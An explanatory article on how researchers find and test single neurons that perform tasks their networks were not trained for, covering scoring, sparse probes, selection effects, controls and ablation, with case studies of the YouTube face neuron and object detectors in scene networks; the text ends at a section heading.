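# Neurons that perform a known task inside networks trained for something else

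## How a single neuron is tested on a task its network was not trained for

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through successive layers of neurons, its smallest working parts. A neuron multiplies each number from the layer below by a weight, adds up the products, usually applies a simple non-linear function, and passes on one number, its activation, which varies with the input. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) gives an example in which a neuron with weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01 receives 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 from the layer below. The sum is 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666. The non-linear function in this example, ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so the activation is 0.666.

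The meaning of "neuron" varies slightly. A convolutional network slides small sets of weights, called filters, across an image. Each filter counts as one neuron, although it outputs a map with a value for every position. In language models, a neuron is any single number in the output of a component. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, a survey by Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), uses this definition, which gives each layer of the language model BERT-base 768 neurons. Many papers write "unit" instead of "neuron".

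Training adjusts a network's weights in small steps to reduce its error on a training objective, such as predicting the next character of a text. The objective usually measures the network's output and doesn't specify what any particular neuron should respond to. A target task is a separate task for which people have labelled examples, such as telling positive reviews from negative ones. Occasionally, a single neuron solves a target task that was not part of the training objective. In two well-known cases, a network trained to reconstruct video frames had a neuron that responded to faces, and a network trained to predict the next character of product reviews had one that tracked sentiment.

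Papers about such neurons make up to three claims: that the neuron predicts the label, that the network uses the neuron, and that the information is only in that neuron. Evidence for one claim can leave the others unresolved. Most of the methods below test the first claim, which is the easiest to test and also the easiest to get wrong.

### Why a network might compute something nobody asked for

The usual explanation for such a neuron is that its computation helps with the network's training objective. For example, suppose a network is predicting the next character of a product review that so far ends in "I am very". The next character is more likely to be the "d" of "disappointed" if the reviewer has been complaining, and the "h" of "happy" if not. A network that keeps a running estimate of the reviewer's opinion will make fewer errors, so training favours it. *Learning to Generate Reviews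 and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017) offers this as a likely reason for its sentiment neuron.

This explanation gives a reason for the information to be somewhere in the network, but not for it to be in one neuron rather than spread over hundreds. Radford and colleagues call it an open question why their result is so neat, and suggest that the type of network they used, which updates each of its memory values separately, may favour such a result. Researchers generally expect information not to be confined to single neurons. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) cite theoretical work from 1981 according to which a network's representations need not line up with single neurons, and many later observations of polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things.

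The label may also be so easy to read off the input that almost any arithmetic on the input preserves it. A neuron may then predict the label even though training did nothing to cause this.

### The search

Sharkey and colleagues distinguish two ways of studying the parts of a network. A researcher can start from a part and try to work out its role, or start from a role and look for a part that fills it. The search for a neuron that solves a known task starts from the role.

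1. Collect examples of the target task with labels, positive and negative. Set some of them aside as held-out data.
2. Run the network on every example, with its weights frozen, and record every neuron. The result is a table with a row for each example and a column for each neuron. The network that Radford and colleagues trained gives 4,096 columns; Gemma 3 4B, a small language model from Google, gives 348,160 if one counts only the neurons of its feedforward layers.
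3. Where a neuron has several activations for one example, reduce them to one number.
4. Score each column against the labels and take the best.
5. Fix the winning neuron, its threshold and its direction, and score it again on the held-out data.

The choice of reduction in step 3 can determine the result. If a neuron's activations over the four words of a sentence are 0.1, 0.0, 2.3 and 0.2, the maximum is 2.3, the mean is 0.65 and the last value is 0.2. The maximum suits a neuron that fires once, on an informative word, while the mean suits a property of the whole text, such as its language. The last value suits a network whose state summarizes the text so far, which is why Radford and colleagues used it. The same choice applies to a convolutional filter, which has an activation at each image position. Researchers who have labels for each pixel can also keep the full activation map and compute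 intersection over union (IoU), the area where the neuron's firing and the object overlap divided by the total area that either covers.

### Scores, with a small example

The simplest rule answers "yes" when the activation exceeds a fixed value. This is a threshold classifier. Take ten short reviews, three positive and seven negative, and one neuron with these activations:

- positive reviews: 0.9, 0.6, 0.3
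- negative reviews: 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.0, −0.1, −0.3

| Rule | Positives caught | Negatives rejected | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" above 0.80 | 1 of 3 | 7 of 7 | 80% | 67% |
| "Yes" above 0.50 | 2 of 3 | 6 of 7 | 80% | 76% |
| "Yes" above 0.25 | 3 of 3 | 5 of 7 | 80% | 86% |
| Always "no" | 0 of 3 | 7 of 7 | 70% | 50% |

Plain accuracy does not distinguish between the three thresholds, and a rule that ignores the neuron scores 70%. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on positives and the accuracy on negatives, separates them, and guessing scores 50% regardless of the proportion of positives and negatives.

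AUROC needs no threshold. It is the probability that a random positive example activates the neuron more than a random negative one, so chance is 0.5. The three positives and seven negatives among the ten reviews make 21 pairs. The positive at 0.9 ranks above all seven negatives, the one at 0.6 above six, and the one at 0.3 above five, so the AUROC is 18/21, or about 0.86.

When positives are rare, balanced accuracy and AUROC can be high even if many of a neuron's firings are wrong. If 100 of 10,000 inputs are positive and a neuron fires on those 100 and on 100 others, it catches every positive and rejects 99% of the negatives. Its balanced accuracy is 99.5%, although half of its firings are wrong. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested 18 scoring measures for this kind of weakness. In one test they deleted half of the positive labels at random, which should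 lower the score. With the label as the truth and the neuron as the predictor, balanced accuracy fell noticeably for only 64% of neurons and AUROC for 53%. IoU fell for about 94%, as did F1, which combines the share of firings that are right with the share of positives caught.

A high AUROC on a balanced test set still shows that the neuron's activation carries information about the label. But a neuron that also fires on clocks could score well if the test set contained few clocks, so a high score alone does not justify calling it a "face neuron".

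### The L1-penalised probe

Scoring neurons one at a time misses combinations. A probe is a simple classifier that takes many activations at once and predicts the label, and an L1 penalty turns it into a search tool by forcing it to rely on few neurons. The fit minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\left(1+e^{-y_i(w\cdot a_i+b)}\right)+\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{d}|w_j|$$

over the weights *w* and the constant *b*. For example *i*, the vector *a*ᵢ holds the activations of all *d* neurons, and *y*ᵢ is +1 for a positive and −1 for a negative. The left-hand term is the ordinary error of logistic regression, large when the probe is confidently wrong. The right-hand term charges a price λ for every unit of weight. Since the price per unit is the same for the smallest weight as for a large one, a weight leaves zero only if it reduces the error faster than λ. Most never do, and the neurons with weights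 other than zero are the selection.

Radford and colleagues found the sentiment neuron by looking at which activations their classifiers relied on, then fitted a threshold to that neuron alone. *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used an L1 probe to pick out neurons that predict when a language model will state falsehoods. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) applied a stricter variant to large language models, capping the number of neurons at a chosen *k*. With *k* = 1, this is a search for a single neuron. Probes that limit the number of neurons they use are called sparse probes.

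The L1 penalty is sensitive to scale, which matters for reading the results. A neuron whose activations run into the hundreds needs only a tiny weight, so it incurs almost no penalty. Sajjad and colleagues recommend first rescaling every neuron's activations to the same average and spread, because activations vary much more in some layers than in others.

The L1 penalty also chooses almost arbitrarily between neurons that resemble each other. Suppose that two neurons always have the same activation and that the probe needs a combined weight of 2 on them. The L1 penalty is 2λ whether the weights are (2, 0), (1, 1) or (0, 2), so it favours neither neuron. Real neurons are never quite identical, and chance differences in the sample determine which one keeps a nonzero weight. A zero weight in an L1 probe is therefore no evidence that the neuron lacks the information. An L2 penalty, which adds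 up squared weights, is 4λ, 2λ and 4λ for the same splits, so it favours sharing the weight equally. Some researchers combine the two penalties, a method called elastic net.

### The selection effect

A search over thousands of neurons will find one that scores well on the task even if none of them carries any information about it. The size of this selection effect is easy to calculate in a simple case.

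Take 4,096 independent neurons with no signal and *n* examples, half of them positive. Split each neuron at its median, so that it fires on exactly half of the examples. Let *X* be the number of positives among the examples on which it fires. The neuron then gets *X* positives right and also *X* negatives, which makes its accuracy 2*X*/*n*. If the firing has nothing to do with the label, *X* follows the hypergeometric distribution, the one for drawing without replacement, and the accuracy has a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of

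$$\sigma=\frac{1}{2\sqrt{n-1}}$$

For 100 examples σ is 5.03 percentage points. The largest of 4,096 independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, about 3.62 standard deviations above the mean. The best neuron should therefore score about

50% + 3.62 × 5.03% ≈ 68%.

An exact count with the hypergeometric distribution gives 67.9%. With 1,000 examples, σ shrinks to 1.58 points, so the best neuron should score about 50% + 3.62 × 1.58% ≈ 56%. The inflation above 50% drops below one point only at around 33,000 examples.

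The best accuracy expected by chance rises slowly with the number of neurons, reaching about 73% on 100 examples with 348,160 neurons. Also accepting neurons that fire on the negatives instead of the positives doubles the number of chances and raises the 68% figure to about 69%. Tuning each neuron's threshold raises it further. *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (Le, Ranzato and colleagues, 2011), which reported the face neuron, tried 20 thresholds for each neuron and reported the best accuracy on the same test set. But real neurons are correlated, so thousands of them offer fewer separate chances than the formula assumes, and the figures above are somewhat too high for a real network under the same rule.

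Significance tests are useful here only if they correct for the number of neurons tested. At the usual 5% level, about 205 of 4,096 uninformative neurons would pass by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a famous example from neuroscience, in which a standard analysis of brain scans found "significant" responses in a dead salmon shown photographs of people. The paper reproduces the effect in a BERT model with random weights, finding many nominally significant correlations between its activations on 300 film reviews and the reviews' sentiment. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 4,096 neurons and 100 balanced examples, a neuron then needs at least 72% accuracy to pass.

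Testing on held-out data solves the problem more directly. A neuron that scored highest by luck has an expected accuracy of 50% on new examples, no matter how many neurons it was compared with. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore advise evaluating a description of a neuron on separate data from the data used to come up with it.

### Controls

If a neuron's score holds up on held-out data, the neuron predicts the label on data of that kind. This doesn't show how much of the score is due to the neuron itself or to the network's training. Each control rules out one simpler explanation for the score.

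| Control | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Majority guess: always give the commoner answer | The score comes from the mix of positives and negatives |
| Random neurons: score as many neurons, picked blindly | The information is so widespread that any neurons would do |
| Untrained network: repeat the search with random weights | The architecture and the input suffice, and training added nothing |
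| Shuffled labels: repeat the search with labels reassigned at random | The winner owes its score to the number of neurons tried, or the probe has memorised the examples |
| Data from another source: test the winner on examples collected differently | The neuron follows an accident of the dataset, such as lighting or length |

Comparing the selected neuron with random neurons is fair only on held-out data. The neuron was selected for its high score on the search data, so it would outscore random neurons there even if that score were due to luck.

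A researcher can estimate the selection effect without the assumptions made above by shuffling the labels. The researcher reassigns the labels at random, runs the whole search again, records the best score, and repeats this many times. In the idealised example with 100 reviews, the best scores would cluster around 68%. In a real network, they would reflect whatever correlations the neurons have. The whole search must be repeated each time, because shuffling the labels for the winning neuron alone would give scores around 50% and make almost any winner look impressive.

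Random weights call for the same treatment, and the result converts into a p-value. *The Dead Salmons* gives the formula: after *B* runs with randomised networks,

$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of random runs that score at least as high}}{B+1}$$

With 20 random networks the smallest possible value is 1/21, or 0.048; with 100 it is 0.0099.

This control is stricter than it looks, because a random network still gives each word its own code. If "dreadful" always produces the same pattern of numbers, a probe can learn that this pattern goes with bad reviews even if the network computes nothing about opinion. The paper applied the control to probes on whole layers of BERT, using 100 random re-initialisations. On the sentiment of film reviews, every layer of the trained network beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. On parts of speech,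 only the middle layers beat the random networks.

The result also depends on which parts of the network are randomised. In a test on place names with the small language model Pythia-160m, the experimenters kept the trained word embeddings and randomised only the layers after them. A probe for latitude and longitude accounted for about 45% of the variation when it read the embeddings directly, and about 38% when it read the output of the random layers. Probes did better on the trained layers than on the random ones, but the embeddings already contained much of the geographic information. These experiments used probes that read a full layer. A single neuron carries less information, so an untrained network may do worse on the single-neuron version of a task, but this has to be measured case by case.

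Testing the neuron on data from another source addresses a problem that statistics cannot fix. If all positives come from one image collection and all negatives from another, a neuron that responds to how the first collection was cropped will pass every other control in the table. Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toward Transparent AI* that methods of this type are limited by the variety of the examples and the quality of the labels.

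### Does the network use the neuron?

A neuron can predict a label very well without affecting the network's output. Räuker and colleagues list "frivolous" neurons as a hazard for interpretability work, and researchers can delete some of these neurons without harming the network. Finding out whether a neuron matters requires changing it and checking whether the output changes.

Ablation removes the neuron's contribution, usually by setting its activation to zero or to its average over many inputs. Zero suits a neuron that is inactive most of the time. But if a neuron's activation is usually near 5, setting it to zero may make the network produce errors simply because later layers receive values they never received in training. Using the average avoids this because it keeps the activation at its usual level and removes only the variation between inputs, which carries the information.

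Clamping holds the neuron at a chosen value while the network runs. Radford and colleagues clamped the sentiment neuron at +1 or −1 and read the reviews the network then generated. Scaling is a milder intervention that multiplies a neuron's activation by a chosen factor. Gao and colleagues used factors between 0 and 3, where 0 amounts to ablation, 1 changes nothing and larger factors amplify the activation.

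A network has no output for a task it was not trained for. A next-character predictor, for example, does not output whether a review is positive. The experimenter has to choose some behaviour that should depend on the target property, such as the tone of generated text, or the difference in training-objective error between positive and negative examples. A drop in general performance is not enough to show that a neuron performs the task. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) compares each intervention with the same intervention on equally many random neurons in the same layers, which shows how much damage any disturbance of that size would do. Strong interventions, such as setting a neuron to three times its normal activation, may also push the network into states that no real input produces. Gao and colleagues suspect that this explains some of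 their irregular results.

A failed ablation is harder to interpret than a successful one. *The Dead Salmons* gives a minimal example in which an input *X* is 0 or 1, two neurons, *A* and *B*, both copy it, and the output is 1 if either neuron is 1. Setting one neuron to zero doesn't change the output, because the other still supplies *X*. The output goes wrong only when both are set to zero. Someone who ablated one neuron at a time would conclude that neither matters. Clamping does reveal an effect, since holding *A* at 1 makes the output 1 even when *X* is 0.

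Researchers have reported that when they ablate an important component of a large network, other components sometimes make up for the loss, which they named the hydra effect. So an ablation without effect does not prove that the network ignores the neuron. A successful clamp also does not prove that the network ordinarily depends on the neuron, since clamping shows what the neuron can do to the output at values the experimenter has chosen.

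### Is the information there and nowhere else?

In the two-neuron example, *A* predicts *X* perfectly and clamping *A* controls the output, so the claims about prediction and use both hold. The localisation claim, that the information is in *A* alone, is false because *B* also has all of it. Localisation claims fail when there is redundancy, meaning that other neurons have the same information.

Trained networks normally have many redundant neurons. Sajjad and colleagues report a study by Dalvi and colleagues which found that 85% of the neurons in pretrained language models were redundant, and that at least 92% could be discarded when the rest were used as features for a particular task. One cause is dropout, a training technique that switches neurons off at random and so favors networks with spare copies of neurons.

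A common argument for localisation compares the neuron with a probe on the full layer. If the probe does hardly better, the other neurons add little to what the one neuron provides, though they might still contain a complete second copy of the information. A more telling test is to delete the neuron's column from the table, repeat the search and fit a new probe on the remaining columns. If the score collapses, the information was in that neuron; otherwise, the neuron was one of several places to find it.

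When an L1 probe has chosen a whole set of neurons, Cavus and colleagues propose further checks, which follow from the penalty's indifference between similar neurons:

- For each selected neuron, find the most similar neuron outside the set. They see a warning sign if more than about 30% of the selected neurons have a partner with a correlation above 0.7.
- Draw new samples from the same training data, repeat the selection and compare the sets by the number of neurons they share, divided by the number that appear in either. An average below 0.7 is a warning sign. This is demanding: two sets of ten neurons that share eight score 8/12, or 0.67.
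- Fit the probe with an L2 penalty and take equally many of its top neurons. An overlap of less than half with the L1 selection suggests that the L1 probe was picking representatives from groups of similar neurons.
- Run the selection on other datasets and other models, and see whether any of the same neurons return.

The cut-offs, including 0.7, are conventions with no special mathematical status. The checks also assess how the set was selected and provide little evidence of its usefulness. A set of neurons can fail every check and still predict the label on new data and change the network's behaviour when someone intervenes on it. For such a case, *The Dead Salmons* recommends reporting the whole range of explanations that fit. In the example with *A* and *B*, that means reporting only that either neuron suffices.

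## Face, cat and body detectors in a network trained to reconstruct video frames

A grandmother neuron is a hypothetical brain cell that fires only when a person recognises one particular thing, such as their grandmother. The term dates from around 1969 and began largely as a joke. The competing view is that the brain represents a grandmother by a pattern of activity across many cells, none of them specific to her. Neuroscientists have since found cells in the temporal cortex that respond strongly to faces or hands, and a few that respond to particular people. It is hard to tell how specific these cells are. The best-known one responded to pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston, but the experimenters had shown the patient only about 100 images. *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?* (2018) cites an estimate that 50 to 150 other images would also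 activate it.

Artificial networks are easier to study than brains because researchers can record every neuron's response to as many images as they like. In 2012 Le and colleagues at Stanford and Google used one to study how a grandmother neuron might arise. They tested whether a network needs labelled examples to form a neuron specific to faces, or whether many unlabelled images are enough. If unlabelled images are enough, they argue, a baby could in principle learn to group faces together simply because it has seen many of them, without supervision or rewards. Earlier networks trained without labels had mostly produced detectors for edges and blobs. Le and colleagues suspected this was partly because long training times had led researchers to keep their networks and datasets small.

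### The network and its training objective

The network was trained on colour images of 200 by 200 pixels, one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos. To see how common faces were, Le and colleagues ran a standard face detector from the software library OpenCV on 100,000 small patches cut at random from the frames. It found faces in fewer than 3% of them.

The network was an autoencoder, which means that its training objective was to reproduce its own input from an internal representation. It had three stages of the same design, each with three layers:

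- A filtering layer, whose neurons compute weighted sums over a small window of the stage's input, 18 by 18 pixels in the first stage.
- A pooling layer, whose neurons each take a 5-by-5 neighbourhood of filter responses and output the square root of the sum of their squares.
- A normalisation layer, which subtracts from each value a weighted average of its neighbours and divides the result by the typical size of the values around it.

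The network had nine layers and about a billion trainable weights. It used separate weights for every image position, unlike a convolutional network, so each neuron had one activation per image rather than a map of activations.

Each stage had the objective

$$\min_{W_1,W_2}\ \sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big(\lVert x_i-W_2r_i\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{k}p_{ij}\Big),\qquad r_i=W_1^{\top}x_i,\qquad p_{ij}=\sqrt{\epsilon+H_j\cdot r_i^2}$$

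Here *x*ᵢ is the stage's input for the *i*-th of *m* training images. The first stage takes pixels as input, and each of the other two takes the output of the stage below. The encoding weights *W*₁ turn this input into the filter responses *r*ᵢ, and the decoding weights *W*₂ turn the responses back into an estimate of the input. The first term is the squared error of that estimate.

The second term adds up the activations *p*ᵢⱼ of the stage's *k* pooling neurons and multiplies the sum by λ, which is set to 0.1. *H*ⱼ holds the fixed weights with which pooling neuron *j* combines the squared filter responses, and ε is a small constant. Suppose an image activates two filters, with responses of 3 and 4. If both belong to the same pool, that pool's activation is √(9 + 16) = 5 and the penalty is 0.5. If they belong to different pools, the activations are 3 and 4 and the penalty is 0.7. Training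 therefore favours pools whose filters respond to the same images. Such filters tend to detect similar patterns, such as an edge and the same edge slightly displaced. The pool then responds to either version, and its activation changes little when the edge moves.

Le and colleagues trained all three stages together on 1,000 machines for three days, minimising the sum of the stages' objectives. Neither of the two terms in each objective refers to faces or any other kind of object.

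### The search for a face neuron

The test set had 37,000 images. Of these, 13,026 were faces from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of photographs of people, and the other 23,974 were random pictures from ImageNet, a large database of labelled photographs. For each neuron, Le and colleagues found the highest and lowest activation, tried 20 equally spaced thresholds in between, and kept the best accuracy. They then reported the best neuron. They repeated the procedure for human bodies and for the faces of cats, with the same ratio of positives to negatives. Le and colleagues give these accuracies:

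| | Faces | Human bodies | Cat faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 64.8% | 64.8% | 64.8% |
| Best neuron, same network untrained | 67.0% | 66.5% | 66.0% |
| Best neuron in the first layer | 71.0% | 67.2% | 67.1% |
| Best of 100,000 linear filters | 74.0% | 68.1% | 67.8% |
| Best neuron, network without normalisation layers | 78.5% | 71.8% | 69.3% |
| Best neuron, full network | 81.7% | 76.8% | 74.6% |

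The paper gives slightly different figures elsewhere for the last two columns, but the differences don't affect any conclusion. Its text and a second table list the best neurons at 76.7% for bodies and 74.8% for cats, and the text lists the cat filter at 67.2%.

The linear filters are the most informative baseline. Le and colleagues cut 100,000 random patches from the training frames and used each as a template. A template's "activation" on a test image was its cosine similarity to the image, which measures how well their pixels match. Each template got the same choice of 20 thresholds. Some templates probably showed faces, given how often the OpenCV check found faces. So 74% is roughly the accuracy of comparing images with the best single patch. Always answering "no" misclassifies 13,026 test images, the best template about 9,600 and the best neuron about 6,800.

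The 81.7% is probably inflated slightly by selection, because Le and colleagues held the 37,000 test images out of training but appear to have used them to choose both the neuron and its threshold. A worthless neuron would gain very little from this. If its threshold starts high enough to reject every image and is lowered past one image at a time, each face adds a correct answer and each other image removes one, and only 35.2% of the images are faces. The chance of ever getting *m* images ahead of the starting point is (0.352/0.648)ᵐ, so the best of a million such neurons would end up about 23 images ahead, or 0.06 percentage points. Luck matters more when all the neurons being compared are good. At 81.7% the standard error on 37,000 images is 0.2 points, and the luckiest of a million equally good neurons would gain about one point. Luck cannot explain the neuron's 7.7-point lead over the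 templates, which went through the same selection and so benefited from luck too.

The composition of the test set is a bigger worry. All the faces came from one collection and all the other images from another, so part of the score may reflect differences in framing or lighting. The body test is less open to this problem because its positives and negatives came from the same benchmark of black-and-white photographs. In that test, the best neuron beat the best template by more than eight points. This is indirect evidence about the face neuron, but it shows that the network could produce a neuron of this kind whose score didn't depend on mixing two collections.

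A different flaw may instead have lowered the face score, because ImageNet pictures often contain faces. In *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) removed every image with a human, primate or cartoon face from a 1,000-category version of ImageNet, and 264 categories lost more than about half of their images. Le and colleagues mention no such screening, so some of the images counted as their neuron's errors may have contained faces.

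The score also depends on how common faces are in the test set. The paper doesn't give separate error rates for faces and other images. The balanced accuracy would be 74% if all the errors were missed faces and 86% if they were all false alarms. If the neuron was right 81.7% of the time on both kinds of image, and only 3% of images showed a face, about seven out of eight images it classified as faces would not show one. The paper's name for the neuron, "face detector", overstates its accuracy if readers take it to mean that the neuron could be used on ordinary video frames.

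### Training without faces

In the paper's best control, Le and colleagues discarded every training image in which the OpenCV face detector found a face, then trained the network again and repeated the search. The best neuron reached 72.5% accuracy, slightly below the best template.

This result and the untrained network's together split the neuron's 16.9-point lead over guessing into three parts. Random weights account for 2.2 points, training on images without detectable faces adds 5.5, and including the images with faces adds the remaining 9.2. More than half of the lead therefore comes from the images with faces, and cannot be explained by the architecture or by training on other photographs.

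The control is imperfect. Face detectors miss some faces, so the second network's training data probably still contained some, and removing them all might have lowered the score further. Images with faces also tend to show hair, shoulders and living rooms, so the control removed these too. It also left the second network with fewer training images, and the paper reports no run with equally many images removed at random. Ordinary variation between training runs is a less likely explanation for the lower score, because the face score changed only slightly when Le and colleagues varied the filters' window size and the number of filters per position.

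Xu and colleagues also removed faces from the training images, but screened them more strictly, with two people checking the images after the software had. Their network, AlexNet, was a convolutional network trained with labels to classify objects, so it is only loosely comparable to Le and colleagues' network. In the last convolutional layer, four neurons in the ordinary AlexNet and two in the one trained without faces responded more to faces than to any of 204 other categories. Five further networks trained without faces each had one or two such neurons, so the result did not depend on a single training run. On average, the ordinary network's face neurons responded 3.63 times as strongly to faces as to the next-best category, compared with 1.29 times for those in the first network trained without faces. The ordinary network's face neurons also responded more strongly to upright faces than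 to upside-down ones, as face-selective areas in the human brain do, while those in the network trained without faces showed no significant difference.

Some preference for faces can therefore arise without faces in the training data, though exposure to faces makes it much stronger. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* reports face-selective neurons even in networks with random weights, and the best neuron in Le and colleagues' network still scored well above guessing after training without faces. Similarly, Xu and colleagues found that monkeys raised without seeing faces could still tell faces from other objects, but their brains showed only weak and variable face-selective activity.

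### Distorted faces and preferred images

A template for a face fails when the face moves or turns, so Le and colleagues tested whether their neuron had the same weakness. They shifted and rescaled ten face images and plotted the neuron's average response. For rotation, they used ten sequences of heads turning from a frontal view to profile. Their conference slides show shifts of up to 20 pixels, scales from 0.4 to 1.6 times the original size, and rotations of up to 90 degrees. They concluded that the neuron is robust to all three.

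Rotation is the most interesting case because nothing in the architecture makes a profile resemble a frontal view, whereas pooling gives a network some tolerance to small shifts by design. But the plots average over only ten faces, which is very few, and the average can hide a face on which the neuron fails completely. The plots also lack a comparison with distorted images of other objects. If the neuron's response to those images rose while its response to faces held steady, it would no longer separate the two.

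Le and colleagues also used two methods to check which images the neuron responds to most strongly. They looked at the 48 test images with the highest activations, and they searched numerically for the input *x* that maximises the neuron's activation *f*(*x*) while keeping the sum of the squared pixel values at 1. They took both results as confirmation that the neuron responds to faces, but noted that the top images may reflect noise and that the numerical search may get stuck at an image that is only better than similar ones.

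Both methods also leave out most of the neuron's range, so they can be very misleading. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in AlexNet that looks like a butterfly detector, because 59 of the 60 images that activated it most were of monarch butterflies. But the dataset had 1,241 pictures of monarchs that the network classified correctly, so 95% of them fell outside the top 60, and 72 didn't activate the neuron at all. Constructed images were no more reliable, since at least 80% of participants saw an object in them for only 4.3% of the neurons in AlexNet's last convolutional layer. Even for those neurons, the object people named matched the category of the neuron's most activating photograph only about a third of the time.

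Gale and colleagues cite the face neuron as an example of a "grandmother cell" claim that rests on people recognising a constructed image. This is a little unfair, since Le and colleagues also measured the neuron's accuracy on 37,000 images, which is much better evidence than the pictures. But the face neuron is not a grandmother cell in Gale and colleagues' strict sense, which requires every member of the category to activate the neuron more than any image outside it. Even at its best threshold, the neuron makes about 6,800 errors. It also responds to faces in general, whereas the original idea concerned one person's face.

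### Repetitions, and other face neurons

Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013) repeated the experiment on cheaper hardware in *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*. They trained a similar network with 1.8 billion weights on 10 million YouTube thumbnails, using three machines instead of 1,000. Their best neurons reached 88.2% for faces, 80.2% for bodies and 73.0% for cats, against 64.8% for the best neuron in an untrained network. The replication wasn't fully independent, because Andrew Ng was an author of both papers, Le gave advice, and the faces again came from Labeled Faces in the Wild and the other images from ImageNet. It still shows that the face neuron was not peculiar to one trained network. A larger version with 11.2 billion weights did worse on all three tasks, at 86.5%, 74.5% and 69.4%, which the group found surprising.

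Uploaders tend to choose thumbnails with a face in the middle, which might help face detectors emerge. To avoid this effect, Coates, Karpathy and Ng (2012), in *Emergence of Object-Selective Features in Unsupervised Feature Learning*, trained on 57 million small patches cut from YouTube thumbnails at random positions and scales. They estimated that far fewer than one patch in 1,000 contained a well-framed face. They also replaced the autoencoder with a much simpler method that clusters similar patches. The best of their 150,000 high-level neurons still scored 86% for faces, measured by the area under the curve of precision (the share of detections that are correct) against recall (the share of faces found). A linear classifier trained on labelled faces scored 77%. Face detectors can therefore emerge without careful framing or the particular objective that Le and colleagues used.

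These later networks also had more than one face neuron. Coates, Karpathy and Ng found a handful of good ones, and describe a neuron that scored 80% as one of the ten best. It would therefore be false to say that a single neuron in their network did all the face detection. We don't know whether this is also false of the original network, because Le and colleagues reported only the best neuron and didn't repeat the search without it. Several near-copies seem likely, since the network had separate neurons for overlapping parts of the image and its training objective didn't prevent them from responding to the same thing.

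### Did the network use its face neuron?

Le and colleagues did not ablate or clamp the neuron, so they had no evidence that the network used it. The obvious test, setting the neuron to zero and checking whether the network reconstructs faces worse, might have been uninformative. In the objective above, each stage reconstructs its input from the filter responses, before pooling and normalisation. The paper places its best neuron in the highest layer. If that means the final normalisation layer, no other part of the network receives the neuron's output, and deleting it would not change any reconstruction. The neuron would then be a by-product of the filters below it, which do affect the reconstruction.

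Le and colleagues also added classifiers on top of the network's highest layer and trained the whole system, with labels, to sort ImageNet pictures into about 22,000 categories. It reached 15.8% accuracy, compared with 13.6% for the same architecture starting from random weights and 9.3% for the best earlier result. The initial training without labels had evidently helped the system recognise objects. It is unknown whether the face neuron contributed, because the classifiers read the entire layer and the additional training changed the weights below it. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) raises the general question of whether networks need neurons that are selective for one category. In the ImageNet system, unlike in the autoencoder, later layers received the highest layer's output, so researchers could have tested the face neuron's contribution by deleting it and comparing the errors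 on pictures of people with those on other pictures.

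## Object detectors in networks trained to recognise or generate scenes

A scene classifier is a network that sorts photographs by the kind of place they show, such as a bedroom, an art gallery or a ski resort. Its training labels name the place but not the objects in it. Detecting objects should still help, since a room with a bed in it is probably a bedroom. The classifications ought to get worse if the object detectors stop working, so researchers can delete a neuron and count the mistakes. This test is missing for the face neuron.

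Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object detectors emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, compared two networks with the AlexNet architecture. One was trained to sort 2.4 million photographs into 205 kinds of place, the other to sort 1.3 million photographs into 1,000 kinds of object. They first tested whether the scene network relied on objects. Using photographs in which people had outlined every object, they removed objects one at a time, always choosing the one that mattered least to the network's score for the correct scene, until the network got the scene wrong. The bed remained to the end in 87% of bedrooms, a bookcase in 96% of bookstores and a painting in 81% of art galleries. Walls remained in only 28% of bedrooms.

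To find out what single neurons responded to, they ran about 200,000 images through both networks, roughly half of them scenes and half objects. For each neuron, they kept the 60 images with the highest activations and marked the region of each image that had activated it. Crowd workers then named what the 60 regions had in common, picked out the images that didn't fit, and classified the theme as a colour, a texture, a surface, a part of an object, an object or a scene. They counted only neurons for which more than 75% of the images fitted the theme, which was about 60% of the neurons in each layer.

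In the scene network's last convolutional layer, 141 of the 256 neurons detected objects. Fifteen responded to buildings, nine to people and six to lamps, with each of those six preferring a different type of lamp. The network trained to label objects had fewer object detectors and more neurons for parts of objects. Each network may form detectors for the components of whatever its labels name, which are objects for scenes and parts for objects. That would not explain why the object-trained network also had 15 neurons for dogs, which its labels did name.

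Zhou and colleagues also asked why some objects have detector neurons and others don't. The number of neurons for an object correlated with how often the object appears in scene photographs (0.54), and more strongly with the number of scene categories for which that object is the most informative clue (0.84). This supports the usual explanation that such neurons form because they help with the training objective.

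The evidence for each label is the weak point of the study. Each label rests on only 60 of the 200,000 images (0.03%), and the workers judged how well a theme fitted using the same images that had suggested it. The "butterfly detector" that failed to respond to many butterflies would have passed this test easily. Zhou and colleagues checked some of their neurons against photographs with outlined objects and found that many located their objects well. Their group later automated this check for every neuron.

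### Network dissection

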